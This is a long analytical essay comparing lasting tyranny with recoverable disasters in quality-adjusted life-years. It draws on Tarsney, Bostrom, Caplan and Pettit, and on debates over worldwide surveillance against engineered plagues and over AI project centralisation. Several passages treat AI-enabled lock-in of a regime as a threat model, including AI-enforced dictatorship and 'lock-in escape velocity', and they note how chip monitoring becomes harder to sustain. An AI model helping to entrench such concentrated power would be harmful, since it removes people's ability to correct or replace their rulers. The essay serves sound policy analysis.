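
Disasters and tyrannies can cause each other, but money spent on preventing one can't be spent on preventing the other, so a government or charity that fears both has to compare them. A plague does most of its harm by killing people, while a tyranny may do much of its harm by making their lives worse for years. Health economists can measure both kinds of harm in quality-adjusted life years. A year in good health counts as one, and a year that a patient would swap for nine healthy months counts as 0.75.

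### Counting life-years

A disaster costs

deaths × life-years lost per death

and the expected cost of a tyranny is

people × yearly loss per person / yearly chance of ending

If the yearly chance of ending is constant, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by the expected duration.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a disaster kills 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 4 billion life-years. Suppose also that a tyranny rules all 8 billion people, and that ten years under it are only as good as nine years of freedom. Each person then loses 0.1 life-years every year. The world loses 800 million life-years a year, which matches the loss from the disaster after five years. If each person loses only 0.01 life-years a year, this takes 50 years.

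The number of people under the regime matters just as much. The table shows how long a tyranny must last to do as much harm as the disaster.

| People under the regime | Each loses 0.1 a year | Each loses 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (the world) | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1.4 billion (about China) | 29 years | 290 years |
| 340 million (about the United States) | 120 years | 1,200 years |
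| 26 million (about North Korea) | 1,500 years | 15,000 years |

A harm can therefore be irreversible for a whole people and still rank below a recoverable disaster on this scale.

The yearly loss per person is the weakest input. Part of it comes from deaths. North Korea's famine deaths average about 7,700 a year over the life of the regime. At 40 life-years each, that comes to 0.014 life-years per person per year, already more than the lower figure in the table. The rest of the loss is fear, wasted talent and choices people never get to make, and nobody has a good measure of it. People who grow up under a regime also get used to it, and if the rulers had designed their subjects to approve of it, a survey would find no loss at all.

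An average also doesn't show who suffers. A figure of 0.1 could mean that everyone is somewhat worse off, or that a tenth of the population lives in camps where life is worth nothing and everyone else is unaffected.

Probabilities are easy to add. A 1 per cent chance of a worldwide tyranny that lasts 50 years, at 0.1 life-years per person per year, has an expected cost of

0.01 × 50 × 800 million = 400 million life-years

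A 10 per cent chance of the disaster carries the same expected loss (0.1 × 4 billion). On these numbers, someone who could remove only one of the two dangers should have no preference.

### How a few durable regimes dominate the sum

Nobody knows in advance how durable a new regime will be. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is an ordinary dictatorship with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending, close to the average since 1946. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI has made it far more secure, with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent. Its expected duration is

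0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,018 years

The secure version contributes 1,000 of those years. Averaging the two yearly chances of collapse before dividing would give 4.5 per cent and a mistaken expected duration of only 22 years. The correct expected duration is also far longer than the typical one, since half of such regimes would fall within 16 years. A regime that has survived for a century is 95 per cent likely to be the secure kind, but knowing this is of little use by then.

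The ranking can therefore depend on a small probability. If this regime has a 1 per cent chance of arising and rules the world, its expected loss is about 8.1 billion life-years, some twenty times that of a 10 per cent chance of the disaster. Without the secure version, which has an overall chance of one in a thousand, the tyranny's expected loss falls to 144 million life-years, little more than a third of the disaster's.

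Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide everything. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* suggests a rough test, which is to ask how much probability of the best and worst outcomes one would have to ignore before the choice changed. Here the answer is about one in a thousand, and people insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely. Tarsney worries more about arguments that depend on probabilities of one in a billion billion. A case for preventing tyranny could become one of these if it relied on a regime lasting a trillion years.

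### Discounting and effects that wash out

Economists usually give later years less weight. If each year counts 1 per cent less than the year before, the 1,018 years count as about 25. Discounting has almost the same effect as adding the discount rate to the yearly chance of ending.

| Yearly discount | Ordinary regime | Secure regime | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 10,000 years | 1,018 years |
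| 0.2% | 19 years | 476 years | 65 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 99 years | 25 years |
| 2% | 14 years | 50 years | 18 years |

A small discount on future harm hardly changes the weight of an ordinary regime, but it removes almost all the extra weight a secure regime gets from lasting longer. Whether to discount therefore matters nearly as much as how long the regime might last.

One reason to discount future harms is that people care less about later generations. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and many philosophers still agree with him. A better reason is that forecasts go out of date. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. Answers from a forecasting tournament implied a much lower annual chance, between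 0.05 and 0.7 per cent. At 0.2 per cent a year, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the world will still look mostly like today's in 350 years.

This second reason applies better to science policy than to tyranny. A locked-in regime prevents the kind of change that makes forecasts useless, so applying a 2 per cent discount to it comes close to assuming that the lock-in will fail.

Tarsney offers a more exact way to think about the problem. An action makes a difference only until some later event leaves the world in the same condition whether or not anyone acted. Such events could cancel the benefit of preventing a tyranny in two ways. The tyranny might have fallen anyway, or the world that escaped it might fall under a similar one later. If *p* is the yearly chance of the first and *s* the yearly chance of the second, the benefit lasts for an expected

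1 / (*p* + *s*) years

If a free world has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its freedom anyway, the 1,018 years therefore fall to 25, exactly as they did with the 1 per cent discount. This happens even if future years matter as much as present ones, because preventing one tyranny does not prevent the next.

Tarsney applies his model to a choice between spending $1 million on health programmes and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. The health programmes would gain 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, with each life saved counted as 30. He makes assumptions that are deliberately unfavourable to reducing extinction risk, including that the money changes humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only two in a hundred trillion. Under these assumptions, if people never leave the solar system, reducing extinction risk is better only when the cancelling events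 have a yearly rate below about one in 83 million. If people settle other stars, the threshold is about one in 7,400.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much well-being as today, the first threshold would rise to 0.6 per cent a year. A tyranny that took away a tenth of life's value, instead of all of it, would need to be ten times as persistent, which lowers the threshold to 0.06 per cent. An ordinary dictatorship, at about 5 per cent, is far above that. The invented secure regime, at 0.01 per cent, would qualify if the free alternative were equally stable.

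Tarsney suspects that political reforms have less lasting effects than preventing extinction, because later generations can undo them, or achieve them even if this generation fails. MacAskill wrote his essay for Forethought largely to answer this view. He thinks AI-enforced institutions could last as long as extinction, and that extinction may be less final than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. At least for someone who thinks the replacements would do as well as humans, these guesses together could make preventing extinction about 75 per cent less valuable than it first seems, but they don't make a permanent tyranny any less bad for the people under it.

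### Published probabilities

Few people have put a number on the chance of a lasting tyranny. In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. That is about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. He called the estimate guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over the prospect.

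His conditional estimates are more informative. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes them in a note:

- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to choose how to use it
- 10 per cent if governments heavily regulate such screening
- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall
- 25 per cent if the number falls to one

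The last two differ by a factor of 250, so for Caplan nearly everything depends on whether any country remains outside the tyranny.

80,000 Hours estimates the chance of lasting tyranny arising in roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent. The last guess is low partly because the charity expects the rest of the world to resist. If it were 20 per cent, the total would be 1.25 per cent. The charity describes all three figures as very uncertain. In a separate guide, it now ranks the broader problem of extreme power concentration among the most pressing in the world.

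Even a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting tyranny can outweigh a much more likely disaster. For a 0.3 per cent chance of a worldwide tyranny that lasts a thousand years, the next table shows what chance of a disaster with 100 million deaths would be equally bad.

| Yearly loss per person | No discount | 1% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 life-years | 60% | 6% |
| 0.01 life-years | 6% | 0.6% |

The four answers differ by a factor of 100, although the probability and duration of the tyranny are the same in each. The table also somewhat overstates how bad the tyranny is, because the 80,000 Hours estimate includes regimes that control only a large part of the world.

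In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says he expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He means that events in the next few decades will probably settle a good part of how well the future goes. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. Good institutions could also become permanent and reduce the variance, so his estimate is not a one-in-three chance of tyranny.

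### Putting permanent losses first

Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. A permanent worldwide tyranny violates the rule, and a plague that kills billions but leaves survivors who recover does not. In 2013 he supported this priority with a calculation. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, it could be home to at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

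10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

On this view, if permanent tyranny would destroy most of the future's value, a tiny reduction in its chance matters more than certainly preventing the disaster in the example. At a loss of 0.1 life-years a year, tyranny would destroy only a tenth of that value, but a tenth of 10¹⁶ is still enormous. Bostrom did not present maxipok as an absolute principle. Taken literally, it would make a century of peace and a century in which half of humanity dies equally "okay".

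Derek Parfit made the most famous argument for this kind of priority in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could continue for a billion more years if anyone survived.

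Parfit's argument concerns extinction and transfers only partly to tyranny. A war that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would destroy about 317 billion life-years, a loss that the worldwide tyranny in the example would take nearly 400 years to match. If the tyranny were truly permanent, it would eventually be worse than that war by Parfit's reasoning, but still not as bad as extinction as long as life under the regime was worth living. If life became worse than not existing, which in the formula means a yearly loss of more than one, permanent tyranny would be the worst of the three. 80,000 Hours allows for this when it says that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse.

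Anyone who counts the future people who would live under the tyranny also has to count the descendants that the disaster's 100 million victims would have had. If the population stayed 100 million smaller for a century, the loss from the disaster would be 10 billion life-years instead of 4 billion, and the tyranny would have to last twelve and a half years to match it.

### Objections to very long sums

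The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's leave out later risks. Suppose each century of freedom is worth *v* more than a century of permanent tyranny, and in every century there is the same chance *r* of losing freedom for good. A world that is still free at the end of this century, counting the century itself, can expect freedom worth *v*/*r* in total. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by *r*, so the gain is

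*r* × *v*/*r* = *v*

Removing the risk for one century gains just one century of freedom, whatever the size of the risk, because there is little to remove if the risk is low, and the free world was unlikely to last long anyway if it is high.

In the worldwide example, a century of freedom is worth 80 billion life-years, which is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure but twenty times the loss from the disaster. No policy could remove all the risk, but one that removed a hundredth of it would gain 800 million life-years, the same as removing a 20 per cent chance of the disaster. Thorstad's argument therefore makes the two harms comparable again, and the choice between them depends on ordinary questions about cost and effectiveness.

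Defenders of the larger sums reply that the risk will not stay constant, because humanity is living through a "time of perils" after which it will be much safer. Thorstad doubts this, and Tarsney notes that most of the dangers people worry about today were unimaginable a century ago. But lock-in may give the optimists a better argument about tyranny than they have about extinction. If AI could enforce a dictatorship for thousands of years, it might also be able to enforce a ban on dictatorship, which would lower the yearly chance of losing freedom.

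Thorstad also criticises assumptions about population. The formula assumes that 8 billion people will live under the regime for as long as it lasts, although birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most large economies. If the population halved every century, that would have the same effect as a discount of 0.7 per cent a year.

### The value of being able to change course

Some reasons for giving irreversible harms extra weight don't depend on the future being enormous. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. People who leave the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but once they build, they can't restore the wilderness. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, because people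 can use what they learn in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to political decisions. Suppose a government is considering an AI-run police force that nobody will be able to dismantle. In the first period, the force reduces crime, a benefit of 10. By the second period, everyone knows whom it serves. There is an 80 per cent chance that it serves the public, a benefit of 50, and a 20 per cent chance that it serves only whoever controls it, a loss of 150. These numbers are also invented.

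| Choice | First period | If it serves the public (80%) | If it serves its controllers (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install it now, with no way to remove it | 10 | 50 | −150 | 20 |
| Wait, and install it only if it proves safe | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Install a version that people can remove | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

An official who forgot that he would know more later would expect waiting to yield only 10 (40 − 30), and would install the system at once. Waiting is actually worth 40, and the difference of 30 is the quasi-option value. The government loses this same amount by choosing a system that people cannot remove over one they can.

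Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. But waiting is not always best. If the chance of abuse in the example were 5 per cent, installing the permanent system now would yield 50, while waiting would yield 47.5. Waiting also has no special value if people will learn nothing in the meantime or cannot act on what they learn.

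Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, applies these ideas to regulation and argues that governments should be willing to pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm, much as an investor pays for the option to buy shares later. He also warns that irreversibility can be used to justify too much, since every death is irreversible and precautions can do irreversible damage too. A harm must also be serious before its permanence matters much.

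Option value favours preventing tyranny when the two expected losses are close, because people who recover from a disaster can still correct their other mistakes. But it adds only a limited amount to the case for preventing tyranny, so preventing a sufficiently large or likely disaster can still come first.

### The complaint of each victim

In 2010 Chile spent roughly $20 million to rescue 33 miners trapped underground. Few governments would spend that much per life on mine inspections, although the inspections might save more people. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that an identified person in danger attracts help that a statistical one does not. This preference favours responding to disasters over preventing lasting tyranny, because the victims of a plague can be identified within days, while most victims of a tyranny that lasts for centuries have not been born yet.

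Some philosophers defend a more careful version of this preference. T. M. Scanlon argues that a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects, taken one at a time, so many small complaints do not simply add up to a large one. Someone who dies in the disaster loses 40 years, while someone who lives a full 80 years under the tyranny loses eight, at 0.1 life-years a year. The person who dies therefore has a complaint five times as strong, whether the regime lasts one century or a hundred. On this view the disaster is worse unless people lose more than 0.5 life-years for each year they live under the tyranny.

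But the ranking can reverse if people judge the complaints before they know who will die. A disaster that kills 100 million out of 8 billion gives each person a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of half a year. If everyone has 40 years left to live, each person loses four of them to the tyranny. Philosophers who compare people's complaints one by one disagree about whether to do so before or after it is known who will die.

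Another view is that an outcome can be bad only if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. A long tyranny changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people born under it would never have existed in a free world. If their losses don't count, only people now alive matter. With 40 years of life left each, they would lose at most 32 billion life-years at the higher rate, eight times the loss from the disaster, and 3.2 billion at the lower rate, less than the loss from the disaster. How long the tyranny lasts beyond one lifetime makes no difference. But this view also implies that setting up the regime did not wrong a prisoner born in its second century, which most people would find strange.

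### Domination without suffering

All these calculations give a harm of zero if a dictator keeps everyone healthy, rich and content. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why something may still be wrong in *Republicanism* (1997), where he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in his choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master allows it.

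This account captures the harm in comfortable futures that a measure of welfare misses. If AI deprived citizens of all leverage, a small ruling group might give them a generous income, but they would still be in the position of Pettit's slave. The account also explains why being able to remove a ruler matters even when nobody wants to.

On Pettit's view, a permanent benevolent dictatorship is a grave wrong, but the view includes no way to convert that wrong into a number of deaths. Anyone who uses it in the formula has to choose a number. If a year of domination alone were as bad for each person as losing 0.005 life-years, or just under two days, then after 100 years a worldwide benevolent dictatorship would be as bad as the disaster. Some people would reject any such conversion because they think domination and death are different kinds of wrong. They can still say that both are terrible,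 but they can't rank every case of one against the other.

### What experts and the public fear most

Surveys show that many experts already worry about concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent). Both also ranked near the top when specialists rated severity. In a European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), experts named concentrated power most often as a risk to democratic societies (55 per cent), ahead of disinformation (46 per cent).

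The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026. Nearly 70 per cent believed that the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and the experts' top concerns included democratic backsliding and companies gaining power over their regulators. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 73 per cent of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian uses of AI.

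Other surveys cover mass death. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a higher threshold, the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Experts thought such a catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. At 40 life-years per death, killing a tenth of the world's population would cause as much loss as 40 years of the worldwide tyranny at the higher rate.

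The results depend heavily on the question, because a person asked what worries them most can think extinction quite possible and still name something else. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of AI researchers in a British survey named a threat to human existence when asked that question. But malicious use, the most common answer it lists, got only 11 per cent.

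None of these surveys asked people to choose between a lasting tyranny and a disaster followed by recovery, and someone who fears the centralisation of power by 2030 may expect it to be temporary. The closest evidence comes from a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put Parfit's comparison to about 2,500 British and American participants, including students and members of the public. Most participants focused on the people who would die and did not think extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors who could recover. More of them agreed with Parfit when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and more still when told that the survivors' descendants would have a very good future.

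## Worldwide surveillance to prevent engineered plagues: when one danger is traded for the other

Some measures against mass death make lasting tyranny more likely, so a government considering them has to rank the two dangers. The best-known example comes from Nick Bostrom, who counts permanent tyranny among the existential risks. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would happen if technology let small groups kill hundreds of millions of people. He argues that in some cases only close surveillance of everyone on Earth and a strong form of global government could protect civilisation.

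### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out grey partly by luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

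Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technical progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom considers this an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

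He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. His own maxipok rule, which puts existential risks first, would therefore count against accepting a higher risk of permanent tyranny to prevent such a disaster. He chose the lower threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale.

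In practice, he worries most about biology. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but hurt nobody, because the strain was harmless. Better tools might have made up for the sect's lack of skill.

The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die, and reducing their number helps less than one might expect. Suppose a weapon devastates civilisation once enough people use it, and that "enough" could be anything from one person to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing users reduces it by 0.3 of a power of ten, out of a range of five, which lowers the risk by about 6 per cent. Bostrom suggests 5 to 10 per cent. To lower the risk substantially, police would have to catch almost all the willing users.

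Surveillance would also have to cover every country, since a plague released in one would reach the others. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to watch its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. His argument therefore leads from surveillance to global government.

### The "high-tech panopticon"

Bostrom's most extreme illustration takes its name from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a name Bostrom says is deliberately Orwellian, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other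 sensors can watch them.

He does not estimate what the system would cost today. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, and savings from reduced crime would probably cover it. For 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. The price per person is about one six-hundredth of the cost of an AI guard in *AGI and Lock-in*.

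False alarms would be a problem even at that price. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse 8 million, about a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the AI could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in ten thousand.

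He discusses several safeguards. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them, and both AI and people would watch the officers. In one version, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. More generally, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system runs and each official sees only what the job requires.

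A government could also build the system and leave it switched off. Bostrom takes this seriously because a black ball might come with only days or hours of warning, while the system would take years to build. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. But he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers some support for this, quoting Robert Kennedy's view that with only 24 hours to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders would have chosen a much riskier course.

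Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on his plan. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical post on the EA Forum, described the plan as a cure for everything, but after a commenter objected, its author conceded that Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour of it. Bostrom admits that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. In a note he adds that rulers with AI police and robot workers could kill much of their own population without facing revolt or economic collapse, though they would also have less reason to. The surveillance might then cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

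### The case against unity

Bryan Caplan made the opposing argument eleven years earlier in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. He argues that a government has to treat people and businesses better if they can leave, and that separate countries can try different policies and copy what works. A world government would remove both benefits, along with the example of other countries, which Caplan thinks undermined Soviet communism. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise warns that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

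Caplan wrote on Econlib that he particularly fears exaggerated warnings of doom will become the excuse for uniting the world. He thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while some that waged "total war" on it starved their people. The comparison works better for slow problems than for plagues, because a country can wait decades for growth to reduce poverty but has to decide whether to prevent an epidemic before it spreads.

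Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* objects to how researchers reach such proposals. It argues that the study of existential risk relies on contested moral and factual assumptions held by a small, unrepresentative group, and that fear of extinction can make extreme measures look reasonable. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state these assumptions openly and let the public take part in the judgement. They also doubt that dangerous technology is inevitable, since governments and companies choose what to fund. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another EA Forum post, raises the same doubt and adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

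These are good reasons to try restraint at the source before watching everyone. But they don't solve the problem, because democratic majorities can also vote for surveillance, and Bostrom's argument holds even if only a few people want a catastrophe.

In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill considers the people who would run the system. If AI speeds up research, he expects new dangers, such as widely available bioweapons, and new ideas that could upset the balance of power. Widespread surveillance would help rulers guard against both, so leaders might build the same system whether they sincerely feared a plague or cynically wanted to stay in office. Even if it secured their power for only a few years at first, that might be enough to reach "lock-in escape velocity", the point at which they could keep extending their hold on power before it ran out.

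### How much protection would justify the risk?

Surveillance breaks even when

fall in yearly chance of plague × years of protection × loss from plague = rise in chance of tyranny × loss from tyranny

Suppose the plague kills 15 per cent of 8 billion people, each of whom loses 40 years, for a total of 48 billion life-years. Suppose also that a worldwide tyranny lasts a thousand years and costs each person 0.1 life-years a year, for a total of 800 billion. If surveillance works for a century and raises the chance of this tyranny by one percentage point, the expected cost is 8 billion life-years. To make up for that, it must cut the yearly chance of the plague by

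8 / (100 × 48) ≈ 0.17 percentage points

In other words, it must prevent one such plague every 600 years on average. The table shows how this requirement changes with the other assumptions, keeping the rise in the chance of tyranny at one percentage point and the protection at a century.

| Tyranny | Plague kills 100 million | Plague kills 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years, 0.1 life-years lost a year | 0.2 points a year | 0.017 points a year |
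| 1,000 years, 0.01 lost a year | 0.2 points a year | 0.017 points a year |
| 1,000 years, 0.1 lost a year | 2 points a year | 0.17 points a year |
| 10,000 years, 0.1 lost a year | 20 points a year | 1.7 points a year |

The benefit of surveillance is limited by the size of the risk it could remove. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 0.8 per cent. The experts' figure is equivalent to about 0.04 per cent a year. If surveillance removed all of that risk for a century, it would save an expected 1.3 billion life-years, which would justify raising the chance of the thousand-year tyranny by at most 0.16 percentage points.

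AI may have made these answers too low. In 2025 the same institute asked experts about a much smaller event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the risk of the larger plague also rose fivefold, perfect surveillance would be justified even if it raised the chance of tyranny by 0.8 percentage points.

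Caplan's guesses imply a far larger increase, of nearly 25 percentage points over a thousand years, if the number of countries falls to one. A thousand years of perfect protection would justify an increase of only about 8 points, even at the fivefold risk. But his guess covers every way the world might come under one government, including conquest, so a voluntary federation might be much safer.

The calculation has so far treated being watched as harmless in itself. If each person lost 0.001 life-years a year to it, or just under nine hours, the world would lose 8 million life-years annually, more than half of the 13 million saved by removing the whole risk at the experts' 2022 level. An official who ignored this loss and gave little weight to people in later centuries could still reasonably choose surveillance.

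### One AI project or several

Governments face a similar choice over AI itself. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A single project might reduce the risks of theft and racing, but anyone who wanted to seize power would need to capture only one organisation. The following month, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

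In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also objected that China would see an American crash programme as a threat and might sabotage it. They expected each great power to watch the others' projects and deter any bid for dominance. This arrangement needs no world government, but rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

Others, including Dario Amodei in an essay of September 2026, want countries to slow AI development together. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a draft international agreement. It would ban the largest training runs and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. This would be much less intrusive than the panopticon, because inspectors would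 watch data centres instead of people's homes.

Chip monitoring may become harder over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take one chip in less than nine years. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices and homes or give up. Chip monitoring is therefore better suited to temporary control than to permanent control, and an agreement could reflect this by setting an end date. MacAskill, who thinks AI could enforce treaties indefinitely, notes that countries might also want AI-enforced treaties that expire.

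### Designs that give less power away

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that amateurs would not need their own machines. These rules affect thousands of laboratories and their customers, and the records they produce, such as a list of people who had ordered smallpox genes, would be of little use to a dictator.

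They may also provide much of the protection. In the 2025 survey, the experts forecast that compulsory screening of DNA orders, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the yearly risk of an epidemic back down from 1.5 per cent to 0.4. But screening has gaps. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. An improved version of the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Bostrom warns that narrow measures cover only some dangers and may protect people only for a while.

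Defensive medicine gives governments even less power over people. Better air filters, masks, early detection of outbreaks and quicker vaccines work against a plague whether it comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature, and nobody has to identify the attacker beforehand. But a disease could spread around the world before factories had made enough vaccine.

A system that has to collect sensitive data can divide control of it among several parties. SecureDNA, a free screening service, encrypts each DNA order so that it can compare the sequence with a list of hazards without reading the customer's design, and several parties hold the keys. This is a small working example of structured transparency. Such a system is much easier to build for DNA sequences than for video of everyone's life, and a government powerful enough to force all the key-holders to cooperate could still defeat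 its protections.

### Do emergency powers end?

Expiry dates are the most familiar protection, and they have a mixed record. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 for the duration of the war emergency, but kept them after the fighting ended and found dozens of new uses for them. In December 1950 a driver, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman. The court convicted him, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government scrapped the cards in February 1952.

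Expiry dates on surveillance powers seem to work best when the public has learned something that makes renewal embarrassing. Britain's anti-terrorism law of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century and then passed a permanent law. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining two was used for the secret bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed. When that power expired in 2015, Congress had to vote on it and ended the bulk collection.

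During the Covid pandemic, technical limits protected contact-tracing data better than promises did. Singapore's government said it would use its contact-tracing system only to trace infections, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Many European apps stored the record of contacts on each person's phone, so the police had no central list to request.

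Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. Part of the reason may be that troubled democracies declare more emergencies. Oversight also often fails when there is no emergency. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein's judgement that democracies with strong courts frequently fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes. Kasirzadeh cites a European Parliament inquiry into democratic governments that used spyware against their own citizens.

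Surveillance against engineered plagues would be harder to end than wartime identity cards, because a war ends on a known date, while the knowledge of how to make a plague persists. Officials could cite the absence of a plague as evidence that the system was working, or cite an outbreak as a reason to expand it. A safer law would end the surveillance unless legislators voted to continue it. When it ended, the law would require operators to delete the data and dismantle the equipment, so that a later government could not simply switch the system back on.
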